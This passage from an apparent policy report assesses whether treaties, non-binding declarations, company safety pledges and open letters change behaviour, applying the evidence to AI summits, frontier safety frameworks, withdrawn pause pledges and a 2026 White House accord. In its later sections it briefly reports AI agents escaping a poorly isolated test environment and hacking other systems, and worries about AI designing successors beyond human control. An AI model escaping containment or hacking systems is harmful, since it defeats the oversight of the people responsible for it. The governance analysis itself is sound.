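*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) draws on a much broader sample than the ten past cases. The researchers collected every quantitative study they could find on treaties among more than two countries. Steven Hoffman, who led the work over ten years, writes that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies. His account was written for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy.

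### A review of 224 studies

The original researchers measured very different outcomes, from child labour to migration. To compare them, Hoffman's team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). An effect therefore meant that the outcome the researchers had chosen changed in the treaty's intended direction, clearly enough to be distinguished from chance. Co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that only about 82 of the studies reported enough detail to be combined.

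The team sorted the treaties into six fields: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, adds that even among studies of social outcomes, two of the largest benefits were for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Countries that joined it had less child labour and received migrants more easily. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and the studies associated it with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them.

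The team also compared four treaty features in the five fields where treaties had no clear effect. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. The signatories of the September Call ask for transparency and oversight but mention no penalties, so their proposal lacks the one feature associated with better results.

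However, these results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties outside trade and finance either failed or have not been studied rigorously enough to tell whether they worked. According to Nautilus, the team analysed 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers had presumably picked those 53 because they were prominent or came with good data. A z-statistic also mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the measurement. A treaty that reduces a problem by 2 percent with a standard error of 1 scores 2, higher than the score of 1 for a treaty that reduces it by 20 percent with a standard error of 20.

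Trade may be an easier subject for treaties, because a country that lowers its tariffs gets lower tariffs in return, and its partners can raise theirs again if it cheats. The effect of the subject is also hard to separate from the effect of the forum. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations had measurable effects and those negotiated through UN agencies did not, but economic organisations mostly negotiate about trade and finance. The finding that smaller forums do better is only suggestive for the same reason.

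Some important treaties don't suit this kind of analysis. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, for example, so there are no non-members to compare with members. The review also excluded agreements between two countries, such as the main US-Soviet arms control treaties or a future AI treaty between the United States and China.

### Countries that comply before they sign

Governments do not join treaties at random, which makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. Suppose 50 governments like open markets and restrict foreign payments 20 percent of the time, while 50 others are wary of open markets and restrict payments 80 percent of the time. Then 40 of the first group and 10 of the second sign a treaty against restrictions, and no government changes its behavior. Signatories will restrict payments 32 percent of the time and non-signatories 68 percent, so the treaty will appear to reduce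 restrictions by 36 percentage points even though it had no effect.

Political scientists have debated this selection problem using a real treaty much like the invented one. Under Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a country promises to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary purposes such as paying for imports. Members choose when to accept this duty and cannot formally withdraw their acceptance. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments accept it to reassure investors. The IMF seldom punishes a breach, but traders and investors can take their business elsewhere, so a government that has accepted the duty has more to lose by breaking it.

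Simmons's data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In an average year, 26 percent of the countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments, compared with 76 percent of the others. Much of this gap came from other differences between the countries. After she controlled for factors such as economic growth and use of IMF loans, signatories were still up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

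von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to look at what countries did before they signed. Among future signatories, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent, starting about four years before signature. This is how the IMF wanted it to work, since it usually encouraged members to remove their restrictions first and urged them to sign afterwards.

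Controlling for economic conditions does not solve this problem if the cause is something nobody can measure, such as a new finance minister's belief in open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, one for whether a country signs, one for whether a signatory restricts payments and one for whether a non-signatory does. Each equation has an error term that covers the factors missing from the data. If the hidden factors that make a country sign also make it less likely to restrict payments, the error terms for signing and restricting will be negatively correlated. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was −0.53 for signatories, which was very unlikely to be due to chance, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which could have been due to chance.

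After this correction for selection, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in its first year without them, and made almost no difference in later years. von Stein attributed between 31 and 95 percent of the usual estimate of signing's effect to selection. She thought Article VIII worked mainly as a screen, because preparing to sign was demanding enough to keep out governments that would not comply.

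Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both deter insincere governments from joining and hold sincere ones to their word when circumstances change. They also argued that governments may reform early because they intend to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for those reforms.

Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections were more damaging. One variable in von Stein's model predicted signature almost perfectly, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. She had also changed several things at once. When Simmons and Hopkins reran her model without the selection correction, the estimated effect for a country one year past its last restrictions was 16 points, compared with 13 with the correction. Most of the drop from 27 to 13 therefore came from other choices, especially how the two models handled the passage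 of time.

Simmons and Hopkins then tried matching, which means pairing each country that signed with a similar one that did not. They found partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 signings, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their partners, but the 95 percent confidence interval is very wide, from about 4 points to 43. Matching also cannot correct for hidden differences between countries, which were von Stein's concern. The countries left without a partner tended to be the ones most likely to sign, so the estimate applies better to hesitant governments than to eager ones.

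The debate did not settle how much Article VIII matters. Both sides found some effect at first, and both found that comparing signatories with non-signatories greatly exaggerates it. Warren and his co-authors later also used matching and showed that the effect of signing depended on whether a country's government had shifted to the left or right. This finding is consistent with the change in the US position on military AI between 2024 and 2025.

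This also casts doubt on the Hoffman team's finding that, in the studies they pooled, treaties showed larger effects when researchers measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. That would strengthen the case for joint letters, which involve negotiation and signature without the legal steps that follow. But selection would produce the same pattern if countries sign just after reforming for other reasons, as many did before accepting Article VIII.

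### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevent proliferation?

Selection is an even bigger problem for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a government that wants a bomb has a reason not to join. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reproduces a list of 13 quantitative studies compiled by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. In six, members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The other seven had mixed results or no significant relationship.

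In 2016, Fuhrmann and Lupu compared members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members, adjusting for each country's general inclination to join treaties, which they estimated from its record of joining others. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This suggests that the treaty's apparent effect did not arise simply because peaceful countries are more inclined to join treaties.

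This correction is clever, but a country's general attitude to treaties is not the same as its desire for nuclear weapons. A government could willingly join agreements on trade, whaling and torture and still want nuclear weapons because of one hostile neighbour.

The data are also sparse. Only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying two or three can change a result, and nearly every country is now a member of the treaty, which leaves few non-members to compare. The treaty probably affected countries outside it too, for example by making nuclear suppliers more careful about whom they sold to, and a comparison of members and non-members would miss that effect. The title of CSIS's article raises the possibility that the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the existing data can't answer it, however they are analysed. That may be too pessimistic,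 but Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is better read as moderate support for the treaty than as proof.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* observes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Iraq tried, and North Korea withdrew before its first test. Inspections therefore seem to make a weapons programme harder to finish, although the data cannot separate their effect from that of the promise not to build weapons.

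### How the G7 keeps its promises

The longest record on non-binding promises comes from the University of Toronto, where a network of academics and students has published yearly compliance scores for the G7 since 1996. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite of what it promised. The network converts the average to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2, so a government that has only started work gets 50 percent.

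van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, scored 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Average compliance over the following year was 80 percent. That is high for texts with no legal force, although it was the lowest of the past five summits, whose scores had ranged from 90 to 96 percent. The same university's G20 group uses the same scale, and its long-run average is somewhat lower, a little over 70 percent.

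The wording of the promises explains a good deal of this:

| What leaders promised in 2025 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Take actions that support biodiversity and restore nature | 100% |
| Sustain investment in programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI | 88% |
| Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |
| Support countries that have trouble with debt | 56% |
| Develop a roadmap, with minimum criteria, for trade in critical minerals | 31% |

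High scores often went to easy promises, as Downs and colleagues would expect. A country that already had a scheme to help small firms use AI could get full marks by keeping it running, and it would be hard for a rich country to go a year without a single action that supports biodiversity. The minerals promise, by contrast, required governments to produce a specific document with specified contents, and no member complied fully.

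Both AI promises in the table are promises to use more AI. Scott, in *G7 France*, writes that AI accounted for just over two-thirds of the 70 technology commitments made in 2025, or about 47. But Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, complained that the leaders had hardly discussed how to govern the most advanced models. The 88 percent scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether these governments would keep a promise that slowed or restricted their own companies.

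The scores are more useful for following one country over time, because the promises stay the same. For the promises made at the 2024 summit, the G7 Research Group gave the United States 95 percent in its interim assessment, before Donald Trump took office, and 75 percent in its final assessment, after he did. A new president can also abandon a treaty, but usually has to announce it and often has to give notice.

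### When a declaration did more than a treaty

In 2006 the Norwegian political scientists Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad compared binding and non-binding arrangements for protecting Europe's environment. Their best example of non-binding arrangements comes from the North Sea. Since the 1970s, two treaties had covered dumping from ships and pollution from land, and commissions set up under them were supposed to agree on limits. The commissions worked slowly, partly because reluctant governments did not want to accept legal duties they might fail to meet.

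Ministers from the coastal states then began meeting separately and issuing declarations. In London in 1987 they promised to halve the nutrients and dangerous substances entering vulnerable parts of the sea between 1985 and 1995. In The Hague in 1990 they listed the substances and raised the target to 70 percent for the worst, including mercury and lead. These targets were far more demanding than anything the treaty commissions had managed. Ministers could agree on them quickly because they were not legally binding. But the declarations came with numbers, deadlines, progress reports and another conference where ministers would have to face each other.

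Governments met many of the targets for hazardous substances and roughly halved phosphorus, but missed the target for nitrogen, most of which comes from farms. Britain, the most reluctant government, agreed to stop dumping sewage sludge. In the early 1990s governments wrote much of the programme into a new treaty and European Community law.

The declarations were only one cause of the reduction in pollution. In 1988 a toxic algal bloom and a virus that killed thousands of seals alarmed the public around the North Sea, and European law also helped reduce pollution. The evidence comes from comparing a few cases rather than from a statistical study, and the coastal states were rich, friendly neighbours. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, notes that some analysts call a problem "benign" when the parties want the same thing. North Sea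 pollution was not quite benign, since currents carried much of Britain's waste to other countries' beaches, but it was closer to benign than competition over frontier AI is. Still, the case is good evidence that a non-binding text can contain deeper commitments than a treaty on the same subject among the same states.

A voluntary text without numbers or follow-up conferences had much less effect. In 2010 members of the World Health Organization adopted a code on recruiting health workers from abroad, meant to stop rich countries from draining poor ones of doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports interviews with people who knew the policies of four high-income countries, held eleven months and four years after the code was adopted. Both times, most of them said the code had led to no significant change. Interviews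 can miss slow or indirect effects, but four years is long enough for some policy to have changed.

### How voters react to a broken promise

If a non-binding promise has any force, some of it should come from voters who dislike leaders breaking their word. Researchers can test this without a selection problem by randomly choosing who reads about a promise.

In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz published an experiment in which more than 1,000 Americans read about one country invading another. Some read that the US president had stayed out of it, and others that he had threatened to push the invader back and then done nothing. The outcome was the same in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 points higher when he had made the threat. A threat has no legal force, so people were reacting only to his failure to keep his word. In a later working paper, Tomz found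 that people were also less willing to support a policy when they learned it would break a treaty.

Tingley and Tomz (2020), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, studied the Paris climate agreement, in which each country sets its own non-binding emissions target. They asked Americans about costly climate policies in different scenarios. Support was much higher when the United States had joined the agreement than when it had made no international commitment. They concluded that even a voluntary pledge can transform public opinion.

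Two years later, Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested what happens when foreign governments criticise a country for falling short. Criticism increased Americans' support for compliance. It worked best when their government had partly kept its promise, and less well when it had done nothing. Even in the case of partial compliance, the government could weaken the effect by responding to the criticism. Criticism influenced Democrats more than Republicans, but it made little difference whether the critic was an ally or an adversary. That is mildly encouraging for a country such as Norway that might one day criticise Washington over AI.

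These experiments show that a promise can matter to voters without being law, but they are less good at showing how much it matters in practice. Participants read about the commitment just before answering, while most real voters will never hear of the September Call. Even voters who do hear of it may not care if they already have firm views. In a 2014 experiment on trade policy, Stephen Chaudoin found that breaking an agreement mainly bothered respondents who had no strong opinion on trade. All of these results also come from Americans, who can vote their government out, so public disapproval may not work the same way in China.

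Diplomats see their governments more directly, though their view may be self-serving. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists who take part in climate talks. Seventy-seven percent supported using the Paris agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57 percent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. The researchers concluded that it works best on countries with good political institutions, a worried public and ambitious targets, which are also the countries that need it least.

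An experiment on autonomous weapons is relevant to AI pledges, although it did not test them directly. In 2016 Michael Horowitz reported that many Americans opposed developing these weapons when he asked about them in isolation, but support rose considerably when he told respondents that other countries were developing them. If opinion about frontier models works similarly, a government that breaks a pledge could escape much of the blame by pointing to a rival that never signed one. A useful test would tell some people that their country had signed a binding AI treaty and others that it had signed a leaders' letter, and vary what the rival does.

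### What carries over to AI

In all of these studies, legal form alone made little difference. Most of the promises that had some effect, binding or not, were watched by trading partners, investors, fellow ministers or voters who could punish whoever broke them.

The studies disagree about whether transparency helps. Hoffman's team found no benefit from it, yet the North Sea ministers relied on public progress reports, and foreign critics cannot object to conduct they don't know about. Publicity may help only where an audience cares and can act, in which case averaging over many countries and treaties would hide the effect. Alternatively, it may change what people tell pollsters without changing policy. The existing studies do not establish which explanation is correct.

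None of these studies can show what an AI agreement would do, because so few countries have frontier developers that a statistician would have almost nothing to compare. There is also no record of dangerous training runs like the data the IMF publishes on payment restrictions.

Researchers could still learn something about the smaller requests, such as sharing incident reports and building testing capacity, if they record now what each government already does, whether or not it has signed. Without that record, a researcher who finds in 2030 that signatories test more models than other countries do could not tell whether this was already true in September 2026.

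## What AI pledges and open letters since 2023 have produced

Since 2023, governments, companies and scientists have published enough promises and requests about AI to compare them one by one with what happened next, though there are too few frontier developers for good statistics.

### Four summits, four declarations

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The participating governments acknowledged in a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to meet again, and three more summits followed.

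| Summit | Signatories | US | China | Main promise on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Propose thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | General support for safe and trustworthy AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary initiatives |

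Ministers made the most specific of these promises in Seoul. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out when the risks from a frontier model become severe, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, 21 months before the Paris AI declaration, and its text contained no thresholds. The hosts had widened the subject to include investment, jobs and energy use. Britain refused to sign because it found the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The United States also refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech. Governments have still not agreed on any thresholds. The signatories of the September Call asked for them again in 2026, but the Paris AI declaration also left them out.

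The New Delhi declaration had the most signatories but the weakest demands. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. The United States endorsed it even though Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as the American news site Common Dreams reported. Later that year, all G20 members, including China, endorsed a US-backed, non-binding text that discourages governments from creating new AI regulators. So the US government will sign a joint text on AI if it agrees with the contents.

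The number of signatory countries tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi AI summits, while the promises on safety became weaker. Hosts who want many countries to sign have a reason to remove anything a country objects to. But the later hosts also cared more about economic development than Britain did, so the desire for more signatures explains only part of the change.

### What the summits built

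The summits have done much more to create institutions than to limit developers. In the week of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models and study their risks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that more countries have since set up such institutes, but it concludes overall that work on responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and the Paris AI declaration recognises it under its newer name.

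The Bletchley governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had an advisory panel with one member nominated by each of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. More than 100 experts contributed, and the governments had no say over the content. The UN's Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, now does similar work for all UN members.

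Britain would probably have created its institute without a summit, since it had already set up a frontier AI taskforce earlier in 2023. The report and the network are harder to imagine without one, because both required a group of governments to agree. They are modest achievements, but they have survived changes of government in London and Washington. However, in 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the Trump administration turned the American institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

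The institutes depend on access that others can withdraw. Several companies agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Trump administration later blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported. While the block lasted, American companies could not keep that promise without defying their own government.

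Good evidence has not led governments to adopt limits either. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's second edition was meant to inform discussions in New Delhi. The report came out on 3 February 2026, and less than three weeks later 86 governments endorsed a declaration that contained no concrete commitment. None of the four declarations requires a developer to hold back a model. In the formula from the first game, the institutes raise *p*, the chance that somebody notices dangerous conduct, but governments have set no penalty for that conduct.

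### How companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House

Companies have made more specific promises than governments. In July 2023, at the request of President Joe Biden's White House, seven American AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

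In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. They searched for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 percent of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

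The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, got 13 percent. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. The lower figure must be closer. There were three questions on weights, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. The five that scored above zero earned at most two points each, which makes at most 10 points, or 21 percent.

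These scores measure what companies disclosed, not exactly what they did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may guard its weights well without explaining how. Other scores are too generous. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images scored 92 percent partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. Every company got its point for reporting what its models can do, but such reports are hard to distinguish from advertising. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

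The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. Because nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed, the scores are evidence of partial compliance but only weak evidence of the commitments' effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify what they changed as a result.

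### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

In Seoul, sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for measuring and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, the main terms were that each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, publish its thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

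By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including the three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise.

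The dates of publication are the best evidence here that a non-binding promise changed what companies did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, and it is hard to think of another reason why three competitors would have finished such documents at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise did not cause those. The North Sea declarations also changed conduct, and the ministers who made them likewise faced a deadline and another conference.

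The frameworks the companies published are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could do much better without developing new practices.

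Stelling and colleagues found the promise about intolerable risk especially weak. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several judged their own risk relative to competitors, which would allow all of them to lower their standards together.

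The frameworks nevertheless now have some legal force. A California law requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. This gives companies more reason to use vague wording, such as a promise to "consider" a measure, because vague commitments are hard to violate.

### Pledges to pause, and their withdrawal

The best-known promise to stop was in Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

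The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also complained that governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. It offered regular public risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work in place of the old pledge.

Anthropic's reasoning matches both games described earlier, in which a player does worst by holding back alone, but the company could have foreseen this in 2023. A pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as competition was making a pause more harmful. Outsiders will reasonably expect companies to withdraw other pledges of this kind.

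Anthropic was not alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June:

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C |
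| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral AI | F |

Z.ai and Mistral still had no full safety framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline. All nine companies did worst on preparing for risks to humanity's survival, where none scored above a D+.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the reviewers chose their own weights, so the exact grades deserve some caution. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP that the method did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, which makes some safeguards harder. But three Chinese developers of such models scored slightly higher, and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. The finding that companies have weakened their pledges is more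 reliable than the grades, since anyone can compare the old and new policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support it. All three made their support conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. They did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

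In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's frontier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without asking the company for a pledge. It lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. The episode shows that existing national law can stop a release within days, which no voluntary pledge has done to a reluctant company. It is not a good model of regulation, however, because officials acted with few published rules.

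### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, eight days after the launch of the September Call, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls. Each company is to:

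- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways"
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

The clause on hacking responds to the summer's incidents, and the outside auditor adds a real check on any company that has been assessing its own work. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and how. The reports go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires publishing them.

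The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments. At the Seoul summit, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set risk thresholds and to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below them. Nvidia agreed to the same terms afterwards. Under the accord's four layers, these companies promise to find and fix problems, but not to stop if they can't. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

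Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a "significant positive step", and its defenders can cite its statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If Congress did that, the accord would have worked like the space declaration, whose principles became a treaty. The accord has no deadlines, so outsiders will have difficulty showing that a company is late. A public promise carries some legal risk because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Two months is too short a time to judge the results.

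### Letters that asked governments to act

Scientists and AI workers have also written open letters asking others to act. In the first famous one, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one.

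Another letter that spring, only one sentence long, may have had more influence because it asked for so little. Hundreds of researchers and executives called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain announced the Bletchley summit about a week later. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already met the heads of the leading laboratories, so the letter probably reinforced a plan he was considering anyway.

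The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN's high-level week, was more ambitious. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI "with robust enforcement mechanisms". *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) lists as signatories 70 organisations and more than 200 individuals, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers.

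By late November 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement or started negotiating one. Part of the difficulty was that the signatories had not agreed on the red lines either. The Global Call for AI Red Lines contains no specific prohibition, although the organisers separately suggested candidates, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Leaving the red lines unspecified helped attract famous signatories, but it gave governments no proposal to accept or reject. The organisers cited the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. Both are poor precedents, because the Soviet Union secretly violated the first and governments failed to turn the second into a treaty.

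The campaign may still have helped lead to the September Call, which came out a year later, in the same week of the UN calendar. The Call asked for capability thresholds and verification, close to what the campaigners wanted. But twenty governments are only "exploring" an institution, which falls far short of an enforceable agreement.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, came from people working at AI companies. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Their main worry was that AI systems might begin designing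 their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

This request was easier to grant than a pause, and the US government could hardly dispute that the signatories understood the technology. Two months later it agreed with China on a dialogue and a channel for incidents, and then signed the accord with the companies. The dialogue could in time produce some of the tools the signatories asked for, but the US government has not yet publicly announced a programme to develop them. There is no evidence that the letter caused either step, and the summer's hacking incidents gave both governments a good reason to talk.

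According to CNA, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request on 13 October. They called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that are good at hacking, and to keep a register of serious incidents, with the register eventually made public. They wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, and to adopt strict containment at once without waiting for governments. They argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough.

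Six weeks later the body did not exist, but governments rarely create one that fast. The Paris AI declaration of 9 November included a public repository and a common framework for evaluating models, but no containment standards. The United States had lifted its block on the British institute two days before the scientists published their letter, so the letter did not cause this.

The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records an appeal that goes further than any of these letters, asking for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. No government has taken up the appeal.

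### Engineering faults or a missing regime

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. CNA reports that he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. On this view, OpenAI's agents got out in July because their test environment was poorly built. The remedy is to build a better one, which the companies have good reason to do because their customers don't want to be hacked.

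LeCun has a point that a system's escape from a badly isolated network does not prove that nobody could contain it, though some campaigners treat it as proof. His argument works well against a moratorium but less well against the October letter, because air gaps and containment standards are themselves engineering remedies. Plane crashes are usually engineering or human failures too, and countries responded to them with common rules on investigating and reporting accidents. Anthropic and Meta made mistakes similar to OpenAI's, which suggests that commercial incentives had not been enough to prevent them.

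Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, also doubts that new rules are needed, but unlike LeCun, she accepts that the law has a role. Four days before the letter appeared, she told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. An EU law can reach companies that sell in Europe, but it gives the EU little say over a model that a company tests only in its own laboratory in the United States or China.

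### Promises and requests against results

The outcomes below are those known by late November 2026.

| Promise or request | Deadline | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley governments: study the risks together and meet again | None | Kept. Three more summits, a scientific report and a network of institutes | Bengio and colleagues, Stanford HAI |
| Seoul governments: propose thresholds for severe risk | February 2025 | Missed | No thresholds in the Paris summit's text |
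| New Delhi governments: voluntary initiatives | None | No limits on developers | Daily Sabah |
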